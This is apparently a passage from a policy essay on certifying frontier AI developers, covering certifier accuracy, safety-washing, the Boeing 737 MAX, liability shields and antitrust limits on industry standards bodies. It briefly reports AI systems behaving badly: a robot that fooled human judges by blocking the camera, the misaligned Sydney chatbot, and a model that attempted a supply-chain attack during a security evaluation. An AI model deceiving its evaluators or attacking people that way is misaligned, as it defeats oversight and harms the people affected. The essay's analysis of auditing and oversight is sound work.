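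A strict certifier that passes the same 95% of adequate developers but only 10% of the rest would certify 76 adequate developers and two inadequate ones. Confidence that a developer is adequate should then rise to about 97% after a pass.

Outsiders would struggle to tell these two certifiers apart, because out of a dozen developers, the lenient one would pass between ten and eleven on average, and the strict one between nine and ten. If people mistook the lenient certifier for the strict one, they would think a certified developer had a one-in-39 chance of being inadequate, when the real chance was about one in seven.

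The lenient certifier can leave a careful customer worse off if the customer relies on it instead of doing its own checks. Suppose those checks catch half of the inadequate developers and never reject an adequate one. Without certificates, about 11% of the developers that pass the customer's checks are inadequate. If the customer stops checking and trusts the lenient certifier, the figure rises to about 14%. If it uses both, and they don't tend to miss the same faults, the figure falls to about 7%.

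### How misplaced trust does harm

Customers would probably stop checking models themselves. Brundage and colleagues say one benefit of audits is that companies and government agencies could rely on a shared assessment instead of each evaluating the model. This would save a lot of work, and many customers couldn't do a competent check anyway. But when 20 customers check separately, one of them may notice what the others missed, whereas if they all rely on the same auditor, they all miss whatever it misses. Journalists might become less careful too, and an editor might believe the certifier over an anonymous employee who said something was wrong.

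Developers can also fool themselves. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) warn in *Safeguarding the safeguards* that work on alignment can give a "false sense of security" to the people who decide whether to release a model. They cite a robot that was being trained to grasp objects but learned to put its gripper between the object and the camera, which made human judges think it was holding the object. A certifier that relied on those judges would have passed the robot, and an executive inclined to wait might then have released it.

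Guest and colleagues also describe a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. Suppose a release would earn the developer $10 billion, and a catastrophe would cost the developer $100 billion and everyone else $1 trillion. A selfish developer will release the system if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is below 10%. But if the $10 billion is the only benefit to society, the release is worthwhile for society only when the chance is below about 0.9%. Now suppose a certificate would bring in another $10 billion of sales. The developer will then accept a risk of up to 20%, even though the system is no safer.

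Certification could also change what developers work on. If the standard gives credit for resistance to jailbreaks but not for research into whether a model deceives its own developer, managers will probably move staff to jailbreak resistance. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can easily check what is easiest to see instead of what is riskiest. The shift would still be an improvement if the staff had been doing something less useful, so a lot depends on who decides what earns credit.

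Finally, a certifier that quietly fixes small problems can hide evidence of bigger ones. In 2023, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, also called Sydney, that was blatantly misaligned. Guest and colleagues think Microsoft could have used existing methods to make it behave better, but that the world may be better off because it didn't. The episode did little harm and made more people aware of alignment problems, whereas the existing methods might not have worked on more capable models. This is a good reason for a certifier to publish the faults it finds, though not for leaving them in a product.

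### Certificates instead of laws

Misplaced trust can also delay legislation. Worley counted it as a success for TRUSTe that governments had mostly left online businesses alone. AI companies might value a certifier for the same reason.

The planned Standards Authority grew out of a stalled federal effort and could now prolong the delay. A legislator who would rather not vote on an AI bill could point to the authority and the six companies' auditors and argue that the industry is already dealing with the problem. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have explicitly substituted private verification for some legislation, by requiring the verification while stopping states from passing several kinds of AI law.

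Certification can also make a law easier to pass, since lawmakers can copy a standard that already works. Aviation is an encouraging precedent. According to Brundage and colleagues, industry leaders championed the American aviation law of 1926 because they believed that aeroplanes wouldn't reach their commercial potential without federal action on safety. In other industries, the law came only after a disaster. American drug makers, for example, didn't need approval before selling a medicine until after one killed more than 100 people in 1937.

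The founders of an AI certifier could show which precedent they mean to follow by supporting a bill that would make their own standard compulsory. OpenAI has at least endorsed the July FRONTIER Act while helping to set up the authority. This is some evidence that the authority is not only a way to avoid regulation, although the bill would also have protected OpenAI from some state laws.

### Safety-washing and Fair Trade

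People on AI safety forums use the term "safety-washing" for misleading the public into thinking that a product is safe or that a company prioritises safety. The term comes from "greenwashing", which a critic coined to describe hotels that saved money on laundry by asking guests to reuse towels for the sake of the environment. An AI company could safety-wash by working on whichever safety problem suits it best, or by publicising a safety team that has no power. This is tempting because it costs less than taking real care.

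Some of these writers suggest outside validation as a remedy. But a weak certifier would make safety-washing more effective, since people are more likely to believe an outsider than a company's own advertising.

One forum reader objected that safety-washing is harder to identify than greenwashing. Anyone with the data can compare companies' carbon emissions, but nobody knows the right approach to AI safety, so critics could accuse anyone whose research priorities they dislike. The worry is reasonable, but the same uncertainty is also a problem for certifiers. If nobody can prove that a developer has chosen the wrong approach, a certifier can approve a convenient one with little risk of being contradicted. It would be safer to certify facts, such as which tests the developer ran and what it found.

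Another reader had studied the history of Fair Trade, which certifies goods such as coffee on the promise of better terms for producers. Big companies' involvement seemed to have weakened the existing standards and led to several weak certification schemes. This reader advised social movements to limit the number of competing schemes, resist business pressure to relax the rules, and beware of flexible criteria. But judging by the same history, a movement can influence consumers much faster by working with mainstream companies than by building its own supply chains, so reaching more people may have required some weakening of the standards.

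The reader called this weak evidence about AI, but still thought that AI companies had to be involved in decisions about safety. The comparison with Fair Trade may understate the problem for AI. Campaigners started Fair Trade and the big companies joined later, so critics could compare the diluted standard with the original. Three of the biggest AI companies plan to write the first standard themselves, and if they weaken it, they may do so in early drafts that outsiders never see.

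### The view that nobody should certify these models

Dobbe thinks that certifying frontier models is wrong in principle, and calls a "safe frontier model" an oxymoron. He argues that software becomes unsafe when it is so complex that nobody understands what it should and shouldn't do, a problem known as the "curse of flexibility", and that general-purpose models have this problem by design. Harm also depends on how a model interacts with people, other machines and its surroundings, so testing the model alone can't show that it is safe. Dobbe expects certification to help companies keep their products secret while giving them no reason to worry about the real risks. He would rather examine each process that uses AI with the methods of system safety, which engineers developed for fields such as nuclear power and aviation.

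This is a strong argument against certifying that a model is safe for every use, but a much weaker one against narrower certificates. For example, an auditor can check whether a developer protects its model weights without knowing everything customers will do with the model.

Dobbe also wrote in 2023 that the inherent risks of these models had nothing to do with their capabilities. That is hard to accept now that Claude Mythos 5 has attempted a supply-chain attack on real people during a security evaluation, because a less capable model would have been less dangerous in the same position.

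### The Boeing 737 MAX

Supporters of independent AI checks often point to aviation. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that if Boeing found a structural problem while testing an aircraft, it wouldn't decide alone whether the aircraft was ready to fly. But Boeing had far more influence over that decision for the 737 MAX than this argument suggests.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. The plane had new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, MCAS acted on data from only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air.

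On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, told the crew to cut power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. They landed safely, but the captain left this fix out of the maintenance log. The next day a different crew took off in the same plane. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The 737 MAX stayed in service. In March 2019 another faulty sensor triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 more people died.

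The FAA had delegated part of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing employees and sometimes overruled its own technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. Boeing also failed to classify MCAS as critical to safety. House Transportation Committee staff, quoted by Good Morning America, say that Boeing played down how new MCAS was to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and more pilot training. The 737 MAX was the twelfth variation on a design from 1967, which made it easier to present changes as minor. An AI developer would have a similar reason to describe a new model as a minor update to one that had already been certified.

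Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had followed the rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure replied that the rules needed to be fixed if a compliant plane could crash twice in less than five months. The head of the FAA denied that the system was broken but admitted that it could improve.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Aviation certification usually works, and the committee's report calls a second such crash extraordinary because flying had become much safer over the previous two decades. Boeing's delegated role was a weakness in a system with mature standards and a good record, whereas an AI certifier would start with neither. Investigators also traced both crashes to a sensor and a piece of software, and regulators grounded the plane within days of the second one. An AI failure may be much harder to explain, and nobody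 can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Boeing also withheld things it knew, while an AI developer may not know that its model is dangerous.

The 737 MAX is therefore much better evidence against letting a company check its own work in someone else's name than against independent auditors. An AI certifier that mainly summarised the developer's own tests would come close to allowing such self-checking, even if everyone involved was honest.

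### Protection from lawsuits

Under some proposals, a mistaken certificate would also reduce what victims could recover in court. Suppose a developer carelessly leaves a filter switched off, and a criminal uses its model to attack a hospital, causing $200 million of damage. If the hospital has a 30% chance of winning a lawsuit against the developer, its claim is worth about $60 million. If the developer holds a certificate that fully protects it from liability, the claim is worth nothing, even if the hospital never relied on the certificate or knew it existed.

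In the earlier example, the lenient certifier would give this protection to 12 of the 20 inadequate developers, and the strict one would give it to two. Those developers would also lose one of their reasons to improve.

Ball (2025) replies in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that lawsuits are a bad way to deal with customers who misuse AI. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. Judges and juries with no expertise would write the first real standards for AI, and plaintiffs would go after the richest company instead of the one most at fault. Only about half of the compensation awarded in American injury lawsuits reaches the victims, while a federal scheme for people injured by vaccines is estimated to deliver 85%.

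These are good criticisms of lawsuits, but they don't justify leaving victims with nothing. Ball concedes that many industries with this kind of protection are among the most heavily regulated in America, whereas AI developers would opt in to a private standard. The vaccine scheme also compensates people who would otherwise have to sue. A certification law could copy it by making certified developers pay into a fund for victims.

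Ball's proposal does include some serious safeguards:

- The protection covers only misuse by other people, so a developer would still be liable if its own model escaped during testing and defrauded somebody.
- Developers that are reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent lose the protection.
- The private certifier audits each developer every year and can revoke its protection.
- The government can revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which removes the protection from every developer it certified.

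The last safeguard gives developers a reason to avoid a lenient certifier, because they could lose their own protection because of a rival's disaster. But officials may hesitate to use it if doing so would expose several of the country's biggest AI companies to lawsuits at once. And the forgotten filter would probably count as ordinary negligence, which the safeguards don't cover. Unless the protection also lapsed for harm that had already happened, the hospital would get nothing even if its case led the government to revoke the licence.

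Ball also suggests weaker versions. The protection could stop above a certain amount of damage, such as $500 million, or the court could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise. LawAI reports that California's liability shield bill failed this session. Connecticut's more limited protection is safer because a victim can still argue that the auditor missed the fault, but it gives developers less reason to join.

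### Grades, expiry dates and withdrawal

Grades could make people less likely to read too much into a certificate, if they understood the grades. An insurer would learn a lot from the AI Assurance Levels, but most customers will notice only the word "certified". A certifier could at least forbid developers from advertising a certificate without its level and a one-sentence description of what the auditor checked.

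Brundage and colleagues want certificates to lapse when their assumptions fail. Each certificate would therefore have to specify the model version, the safety settings, how customers access the model, and which changes require a new review. Aviation and information security have comparable rules, but AI companies update their products much more often, and nobody has agreed on how large a change should count. People will learn to ignore suspensions if the certifier issues one after every small update, but if it waits for large updates, it may miss an engineer relaxing a filter.

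Publishing the auditor's reasons would probably help more. Brundage and colleagues want each report to give the audit's scope and assurance level, the auditor's conclusions and reservations, and the reasoning behind them. It would also list what the auditor left out and why, including any access the company refused. If the company has no good reason for refusing, the auditor should count the refusal against it. Reports should also list problems that the company fixed before publication, because otherwise readers can't tell a company that passed easily from one that had to fix a dozen faults first.

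The certifier also has to withdraw certificates publicly. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body run a public website showing each company's lead auditor and latest audit conclusions. Partnership on AI recommends that the bodies overseeing auditors keep public registers, accept complaints and whistleblower reports, and publish disciplinary outcomes. These measures would make a withdrawal hard to hide, but someone still has to order it, and TRUSTe hardly ever did. A certifier may find it easier to act if it can first suspend a certificate for a few weeks.

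Even with these remedies, the public would not know whether the certifier passes 60% of inadequate developers or 10%. An oversight body could test this by having a developer plant known faults, such as a disabled monitor or a missing test record, and counting how many the auditor finds. The result would be only a rough guide, because planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, but it would reveal an auditor that missed most of them.

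### The alternative to certification

The best reply to these worries is that the public already relies on something worse, developers' judgment of their own safety. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, argues that companies shouldn't assess their own safety, whether AI turns out to be a normal technology or an unusually dangerous one. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece from Fathom in the Washington Examiner, makes the same complaint about the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, which require developers to publish a safety framework but leave them to evaluate themselves.

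In the earlier example, if all 100 developers announce that they are safe, the announcements carry no information, and an outsider should remain 80% confident in each developer. Even the lenient certifier provides more information than that. A developer that reports on itself can also choose which tests to mention. Brundage and colleagues found that developers' reports on new models often omit details of the methods and sometimes don't name the outside testers.

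A certificate can mislead people more than a developer's own claims do, even if the certificate is more accurate. People expect a company to praise itself, and many of them discount what it says, but they may not discount a certificate enough.

This is a reason for outside checks, but not necessarily for a single pass-or-fail verdict. METR's October review of Anthropic had no pass mark, so METR could agree with the company's low risk rating and still criticise the evidence for it. A certificate could easily have left out the criticism. Most customers won't read a long review, so the auditor should also write a short summary for them rather than leave that to the developer's marketing department.

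## Exclusion of competitors and outside researchers

A certifier can also fail people who deserve to pass. Worley worried that an industry body might become a guild, an association that decides who may practise a trade, and keep out qualified researchers. But he also suggested that the body could recruit members by excluding non-members from the market. That threat could ruin careful developers outside the body as well as bring in the remaining reckless ones.

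In the earlier example of 100 developers, the strict certifier refused 22, four of which did adequate safety work. Under a voluntary scheme, those four would lose some customers. If the members had kept uncertified developers out of the market, the four would lose all their customers. A lenient certifier doesn't solve this, because four of the 12 developers it refused in the example also did adequate safety work.

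### Who could be shut out

Fixed costs would hurt smaller developers. If an audit cost every developer $20 million a year, including staff and records, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million. Thomas isn't worried about start-ups that train frontier models, because taking part would cost them a tiny amount compared with computing. He wants them in the industry body so that they have a say in its rules. He is probably right about these start-ups, but many small companies adapt somebody else's model or train modest ones of their own. Although his threshold would exempt them from the rules, the exemption wouldn't give them the certification mark, so it wouldn't help them sell to a hospital or bank that buys only certified AI.

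A certification standard could exclude open-weight developers if it were designed around other companies' methods. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private, so they can watch for misuse, ban accounts, add filters and switch a model off. If the standard required these specific measures, every open-weight developer would fail before anyone had tested its model. Some would deserve to fail, since it is harder to prevent misuse of a model that people can download and alter. But a fair standard would be based on how much dangerous help an attacker could get by any route, including theft, so a closed developer with poor security might also do badly.

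Thomas's design excludes companies that deploy open-weight models from the industry body. They would answer to the government supervisor instead. His levy on computing would still raise their costs, so they would help pay for a body in which they had no vote. In return, the public would pay to test their models. If a model failed, anyone who wanted to fix and retest it would have to pay for the second test.

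Rival auditors could lose their whole market at once if the body refused to approve them, because there are perhaps a dozen possible clients. The planned Standards Authority, which would approve auditors, could exclude good ones unintentionally. For example, it might require three years' experience of auditing frontier models as a precaution, but a new firm couldn't get that experience without already being approved.

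The researchers Worley had in mind are harder to exclude, because a certifier can't stop anybody from publishing. It could still hurt them if developers gave inside access only to people with an approved credential, or if only established methods counted toward the standard. AI safety has relied heavily on outsiders. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to start the field, attended neither high school nor college, and Worley posted his own proposal on an internet forum. But many unorthodox ideas are wrong, and a certifier needn't treat them all as equally good. It can judge researchers by whether others can repeat their results, without having to agree with their theories.

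Worley also wanted his industry body to be a clearinghouse for research funding. That would make a guild much more dangerous, because a researcher who offended one committee could lose both a grant and access to models. This alone is enough reason for a certifier to stay out of funding.

### What licences do in other occupations

Economists have studied exclusion most closely in occupations that legally require a licence, such as dentistry. Hayne Leland gave the main argument for licensing in 1979, when he showed that a minimum standard of quality can help a market in which buyers can't tell good sellers from bad ones.

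In Akerlof's used-car example, quality ranges from 0 to 2, and buyers value a car at one and a half times its quality. Without a minimum standard, no cars sell. If the law bans the sale of cars with a quality below 2/3, the remaining cars have an average quality of 4/3 and are worth 2 on average to a buyer. If buyers compete and pay 2, every remaining owner is willing to sell.

Leland also warned that a profession might choose the wrong minimum for itself, and that it would often be too high. In the example, the owners of the best quarter of the cars would prefer a minimum of 1.5:

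| Minimum quality | Share of cars sold | Price | Gain from trade, per car in existence | Average profit for the best quarter's owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 67% | 2 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 25% | 2.63 | 0.22 | 0.88 |

Raising the minimum from 2/3 to 1.5 halves the total gain but more than triples the profits of the owners who can still sell.

An industry body can be too lenient, as DeMarzo and colleagues' theory holds, and still exclude competitors, because a standard can be easy for its members to meet and hard for everyone else. If the founders of an AI certifier wrote their existing practices into its standard, they would not have to change anything, while a newcomer with different methods might have to rebuild its safety work from scratch. So a high failure rate among outsiders isn't evidence that a certifier is strict.

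The used-car example also leaves out harm to people who aren't buyers, so a minimum standard that looks too high to an AI company's customers might still be right for the public.

Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger surveyed American workers and found that those with a licence earned about 18% more than comparable workers without one, though some of this gap may reflect skills that the survey didn't measure. Government certification, which lets uncertified people go on working, had a much smaller effect on pay. Kleiner also found that in occupations that only some states license, such as librarian and dietitian, employment grew about 20% faster in the states that required no licence.

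The benefits are harder to find. Kleiner and Robert Kudrle studied new Air Force recruits and found that those from states with stricter dental licensing didn't have healthier teeth, although dentists there charged more. But Mark Anderson and colleagues found in 2020 that early American laws requiring midwives to be licensed had reduced deaths among mothers by several percent. Many midwives at the time had little formal training, so even a modest minimum standard could prevent some dangerous practice.

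If that explanation is right, a certifier does the most good by excluding plainly dangerous developers and gains little by ranking competent ones. Refusing a developer because it never tests whether its model can help with biological weapons is much easier to defend than refusing one because it tests in an unusual way.

### Licences for safety officers and auditors

Thomas proposes that each developer name "safety officers" to sit on a joint committee, which could report new risks directly to the industry body's board. He models the committee on one that advises the electricity grid's industry body. Under his proposal, the industry body could also require the officers who sign off on a model's safety tests to hold a licence, which would make them personally accountable.

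A licence belongs to the person who holds it, which could strengthen the position of safety staff who now depend entirely on their employer. A safety officer who refuses to sign may lose a job but can take the licence to another company. An officer who signs carelessly can lose the right to sign anywhere. Thomas compares the industry body to the professional bodies that lawyers and actuaries have.

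Licensing could also weaken officers if their employers controlled the licence. An officer who publicly accused a developer of recklessness might face a complaint to a body that the developer helps to run. The independent board majority that Thomas proposes would offer some protection, but he doesn't specify who would hear such a case. The rules should state that public criticism isn't grounds for losing a licence, and industry governors shouldn't judge disciplinary cases.

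The scheme would probably do little harm to the labour market. If a dozen developers each needed ten licensed officers, it would cover 120 people, and anyone else could still do safety research without a licence. The danger is that once a licence exists, a developer may find it convenient to require one for every safety job, and a grant-maker may do the same. An exam that anybody can sit would exclude fewer people than a rule demanding a particular degree or years of employment at a large company.

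Britain's first steps toward possible certification cover the people who check AI rather than those who build it. In September 2025 the UK government published a roadmap for AI assurance, its term for services that measure and check whether AI systems are trustworthy. The government planned to convene a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and set out the skills the work requires. These could later become the basis for certifying or registering assurance professionals.

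This order is sensible, because a voluntary code excludes nobody while people are still arguing about what a good AI auditor needs to know. But if government departments and large companies start hiring only from the register, registration would work much like a licence even though no law required it. A register should therefore have more than one way in, such as an exam for experienced auditors who know little about AI and a practical test for AI researchers who have never audited a company.

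### Four antitrust cases

Excluded companies can sue under American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and companies that jointly run a certifier can violate it by using the certifier against a rival, as four Supreme Court cases show.

*Radiant Burners* (1961) concerned the American Gas Association, which tested gas appliances and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. Its members included gas utilities and makers of rival burners. The association twice refused the seal to a heater made by Radiant Burners, a small manufacturer. The company alleged that its heater was safer and more efficient than some approved ones, that the tests weren't objective, that competitors had influenced them, and that utilities would not supply gas for the heater. The lower courts dismissed the case because the company hadn't shown any harm to the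 general public. The Supreme Court revived it, holding that a joint refusal to supply gas could be illegal even if the victim was too small to matter to the wider economy.

The closest equivalent in AI would be an agreement among cloud companies not to rent computing power to uncertified developers. Google would be in an awkward position because it co-founded the Standards Authority and runs one of the largest clouds.

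In *Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held an engineering society liable for what its volunteers had done in its name, even though the society had neither approved the plan nor gained from it. Hydrolevel made a device that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An official of the dominant manufacturer, McDonnell & Miller, was vice-chairman of the society's subcommittee that interpreted the relevant safety code. He helped draft an inquiry to the society about devices like Hydrolevel's. The subcommittee's chairman, who worked for an insurance company and had also helped with the inquiry, replied with a letter implying that such devices were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople then showed the letter to customers.

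An AI certifier will be tempted to rely on developers' employees too, because it will often have to interpret vague clauses and the best experts work for developers. An engineer from one company could write an opinion that a rival's monitoring method "does not provide adequate assurance", and few outsiders would know enough to object.

*Allied Tube* (1988) concerned a model electrical code that many states and cities copied into law. A maker of plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electric wires, wanted the code to allow its product in buildings. Steel producers recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code, paid more than $100,000 in expenses and told them how to vote. The association voted 394 to 390 against allowing plastic conduit. The steel companies had broken none of the association's rules, and they argued that they were only trying to influence legislation,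 which antitrust law generally permits. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the companies had exercised their power inside a private body whose members included companies with money at stake.

If Congress adopts the Standards Authority's first standard, the founders' influence over a private standard could become influence over the law. Following the authority's own voting rules wouldn't necessarily protect the founders.

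The most recent case, *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners* (2015), concerned a state licensing board on which practising dentists held six of the eight seats. When people without dental licences began offering teeth whitening, dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop, and it claimed the states' immunity from antitrust law. The Supreme Court ruled that a board controlled by active members of the profession gets this immunity only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions and be able to veto or change them.

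The Standards Authority isn't a state board, so it has no such immunity. But the ruling sets out a reasonable principle that competitors may get legal protection for regulating their market if someone who isn't a competitor can overrule them.

### How the law would treat the Standards Authority

Courts have become more lenient toward standards bodies since *Radiant Burners*. *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (Hovenkamp, 2026) explains that they now apply the "rule of reason" to genuine standard-setting, weighing its effects instead of condemning it outright. A challenger must show that the body has market power and that its standard actually limits competition on price or quality. Hovenkamp notes that a body covering a whole industry usually has market power. The Standards Authority might have it too, if customers came to regard its approval as essential.

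That wouldn't make its standards illegal. In *Eliason*, a federal appeals court upheld a sanitation body's refusal to approve a company's commercial refrigerator. Manufacturers could read the construction requirements in advance, and states could use them in their own safety rules. The court held that a challenger must show either that the body treated it worse than its competitors or that the whole process was plainly unreasonable and harmful to competition. Hovenkamp concludes that courts nearly always approve reasonable processes and defer to the experts who write the standards.

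This helps an honest certifier more than it helps an excluded company. If the standard required every developer to be able to switch off a released model, an open-weight developer would struggle to prove discrimination, because the rule would apply equally to all developers even though only some could obey it.

Hovenkamp distinguishes setting standards from agreeing to hold back innovation. He thinks members of a standards body may agree not to use or deploy a product that the body has identified as unsafe. But he wouldn't trust competitors to choose how fast AI should improve, because they would choose the most profitable pace rather than the best one for society. In 1969, for example, the Justice Department sued American car makers for agreeing not to compete on pollution controls, and the companies settled.

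This leaves the Standards Authority free to do much of its job but puts the most ambitious part in doubt. A rule that no member may release a model until it passes a test of whether it helps with cyberattacks would slow development only when a model failed. Limiting each member to two releases a year, however, would look like a cartel even if it made the world safer. Yet in Worley's race game, a certifier would do the most good by proving to each company that its rivals were keeping to an agreed pace.

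### The subscribers' lawsuit

A court may soon have to consider such an agreement. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies on behalf of subscribers across the country, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The plaintiffs argue that an agreement to improve more slowly gives subscribers less for their money.

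The plaintiffs object to rivals making a private deal to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. The Next Web's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) explains that their complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or minutes. The complaint cites Amodei's remark that some safety talks would need an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. It also cites OpenAI's policy chief, who confirmed that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier. The plaintiffs want triple damages and an injunction.

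The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement. American law lets companies follow a competitor's public lead, and statements by several executives that slower would be safer are not obviously a contract. The work that OpenAI confirmed is better evidence for the plaintiffs, but it may have been about standards, which the law treats more leniently.

The suit matters to a certifier, even though it is about companies restraining themselves and so doesn't raise the guild objection directly. If the Standards Authority's tests delayed every member's next model by three months, subscribers could argue that the standard was the slowdown agreement in another form. The authority's lawyers will probably advise it to record why each test is needed, which would be useful anyway. They may also advise against any rule strict enough to delay a release, which would be much worse for safety.

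### Should the developers get an exemption?

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI needn't wait for one. Politicians from both parties had already been working on the idea. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, backed a narrow exemption for AI companies that share information about threats. Senators also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

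The request met strong opposition. Republican senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate free of antitrust law. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an exemption. Giving his personal opinion, he called the regulations they want "barriers to entry" that would protect them from challengers (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). Critics of big technology companies agree with him, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

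Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, but the safety concern could still be real, because a rule can protect both the public and incumbents. That overlap makes the guild objection hard to resolve. It is more useful to ask whether developers need the exemption to do the safety work.

The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument over an antitrust waiver suggests. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. Companies can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue, and some of the experts suggested using that process for joint safety work. One warned of the "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive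 standards" in the name of safety.

Another expert doubted that agencies or courts should weigh safety against lost competition at all. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to weigh the two in a case against a society of professional engineers, which had defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. An agreement among AI companies to slow down is more like that ban than like a product test. If a slowdown is worth having, Congress or a regulator should probably impose it.

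The White House accord has made the legal position less clear. Austin writes in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026) that the accord looks like a "soft antitrust waiver" because it gives federal approval for the companies to meet regularly and set safety standards. Austin adds that the administration could also use antitrust law as a threat, punishing only the cooperation it dislikes. Ferguson attended the signing, revealed the next morning that his agency was investigating several of the signatories, and joined the administration's AI task force days later. The accord also wouldn't necessarily protect anyone from private lawsuits. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies couldn't excuse price-fixing by showing that officials had known about it and gone along with it.

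A narrow antitrust exemption for sharing warnings about attacks and dangerous model behaviour seems worthwhile, because sharing them would exclude nobody and a delay could do harm. Exempting the Standards Authority's decisions about who passes would be a mistake while the authority has no supervisor, because antitrust law is one of the few protections that excluded companies have. Hovenkamp notes that the association in *Allied Tube* later reversed itself under antitrust pressure, and that builders now use plastic conduit widely. Thomas would exempt safety coordination too, but under a federal supervisor that could veto the industry body's rules, which is close to the bargain in the dental case.

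### Protecting outsiders

Lawsuits are slow, and a start-up could run out of money years before it won one. The certifier's own rules therefore matter more.

The simplest protection is to apply compulsory rules only to the largest developers. Thomas would do this with a computing threshold, and would let the supervisor add companies that had clearly arranged their business to avoid the rules. Anthropic's white paper recommends tests based on a company's finances instead. A financial threshold exempts small firms more reliably, but it could also exempt one with a very dangerous model. A computing threshold could cover a small firm that spent almost all its money on one training run.

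Small developers also need affordable certification if their customers demand it. Suppose a basic audit costs $1 million and ten small developers want one each year. Six large developers could pay for all ten with about $1.7 million each, which they would hardly notice. They may object to subsidising their competitors, but if the certificate exists to protect the public, the public loses when a safe product goes without one because its maker couldn't afford the fee.

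The criteria should describe results wherever possible. A clause might require that a skilled team fail to extract certain information within a set number of hours, and let the developer choose how to prevent this. Any developer could then propose a new method and show that it works. Testers can't yet measure many of the results that matter, so the standard will sometimes have to name a method. In those cases, the certifier should accept equivalent methods and publish its reasons when it rejects a proposed alternative.

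Appeals need to be open to nonmembers. Thomas designed his appeals process for developers that dispute a finding, but a rejected auditor or open-weight developer should have the same right. They should get a quick decision, since a company that waits a year for a ruling may have missed two generations of models. Nobody who works for a competitor or helped write the question should write or judge the interpretation. In *Hydrolevel*, the chairman who wrote the reply had helped with the inquiry.

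A majority of independent directors also helps, if they really are independent. Thomas borrows FINRA's rule that they can have no material business relationship with a member. But he accepts that each founding developer might need its own seat at first, with elections for the industry seats starting once the membership passes a certain size. This early period is the most dangerous for outsiders because the founders will be writing the first standard, so the independent directors should hold a majority from the first meeting.

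### When a refusal is fair

A certifier exists to exclude some applicants. If everyone could pass, the certificate would carry no information, and a developer that skips basic safety tests ought to lose customers as a result. The other members may benefit from losing a competitor this way, but that doesn't make the exclusion an abuse.

A refusal is an abuse if the certifier would have passed a member on the same evidence, if the failed requirement has little to do with danger, or if members punish the refused company beyond withholding the mark, as the gas utilities allegedly did. An outside reviewer could check for unequal treatment by removing the companies' names from some old applications and asking a second team to decide them again. With only a dozen frontier developers, the team might often guess whose application it was reading, so the check would work better on applications from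 auditors and small developers.

Open-weight models are the hardest case. An honest certifier might refuse to certify a very capable open-weight model because it failed a fair test of how easily attackers can misuse it, and that refusal would please every developer of closed models on the certifier's board. The refusal would still be right if a closed model with equally weak protection against misuse and theft would also fail. To convince anyone of that, the certifier would have to publish the test and show that it had used it on its own founders' models.

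## Money and people taken from safety research

Worley's last objection was that an industry body might take money and staff from technical safety research. That would do harm only to the extent that they would otherwise have done more valuable safety work. A donor who funds the certifier instead of an alignment laboratory may therefore do no harm, and a developer that pays for its certificate out of its advertising budget takes no money from safety research.

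If a certification body spent $100 million a year and 10% of that would otherwise have paid for safety research, it would have to improve developers' safety practice enough to make up for $10 million of lost research. If the share were 80%, it would have to make up for $80 million.

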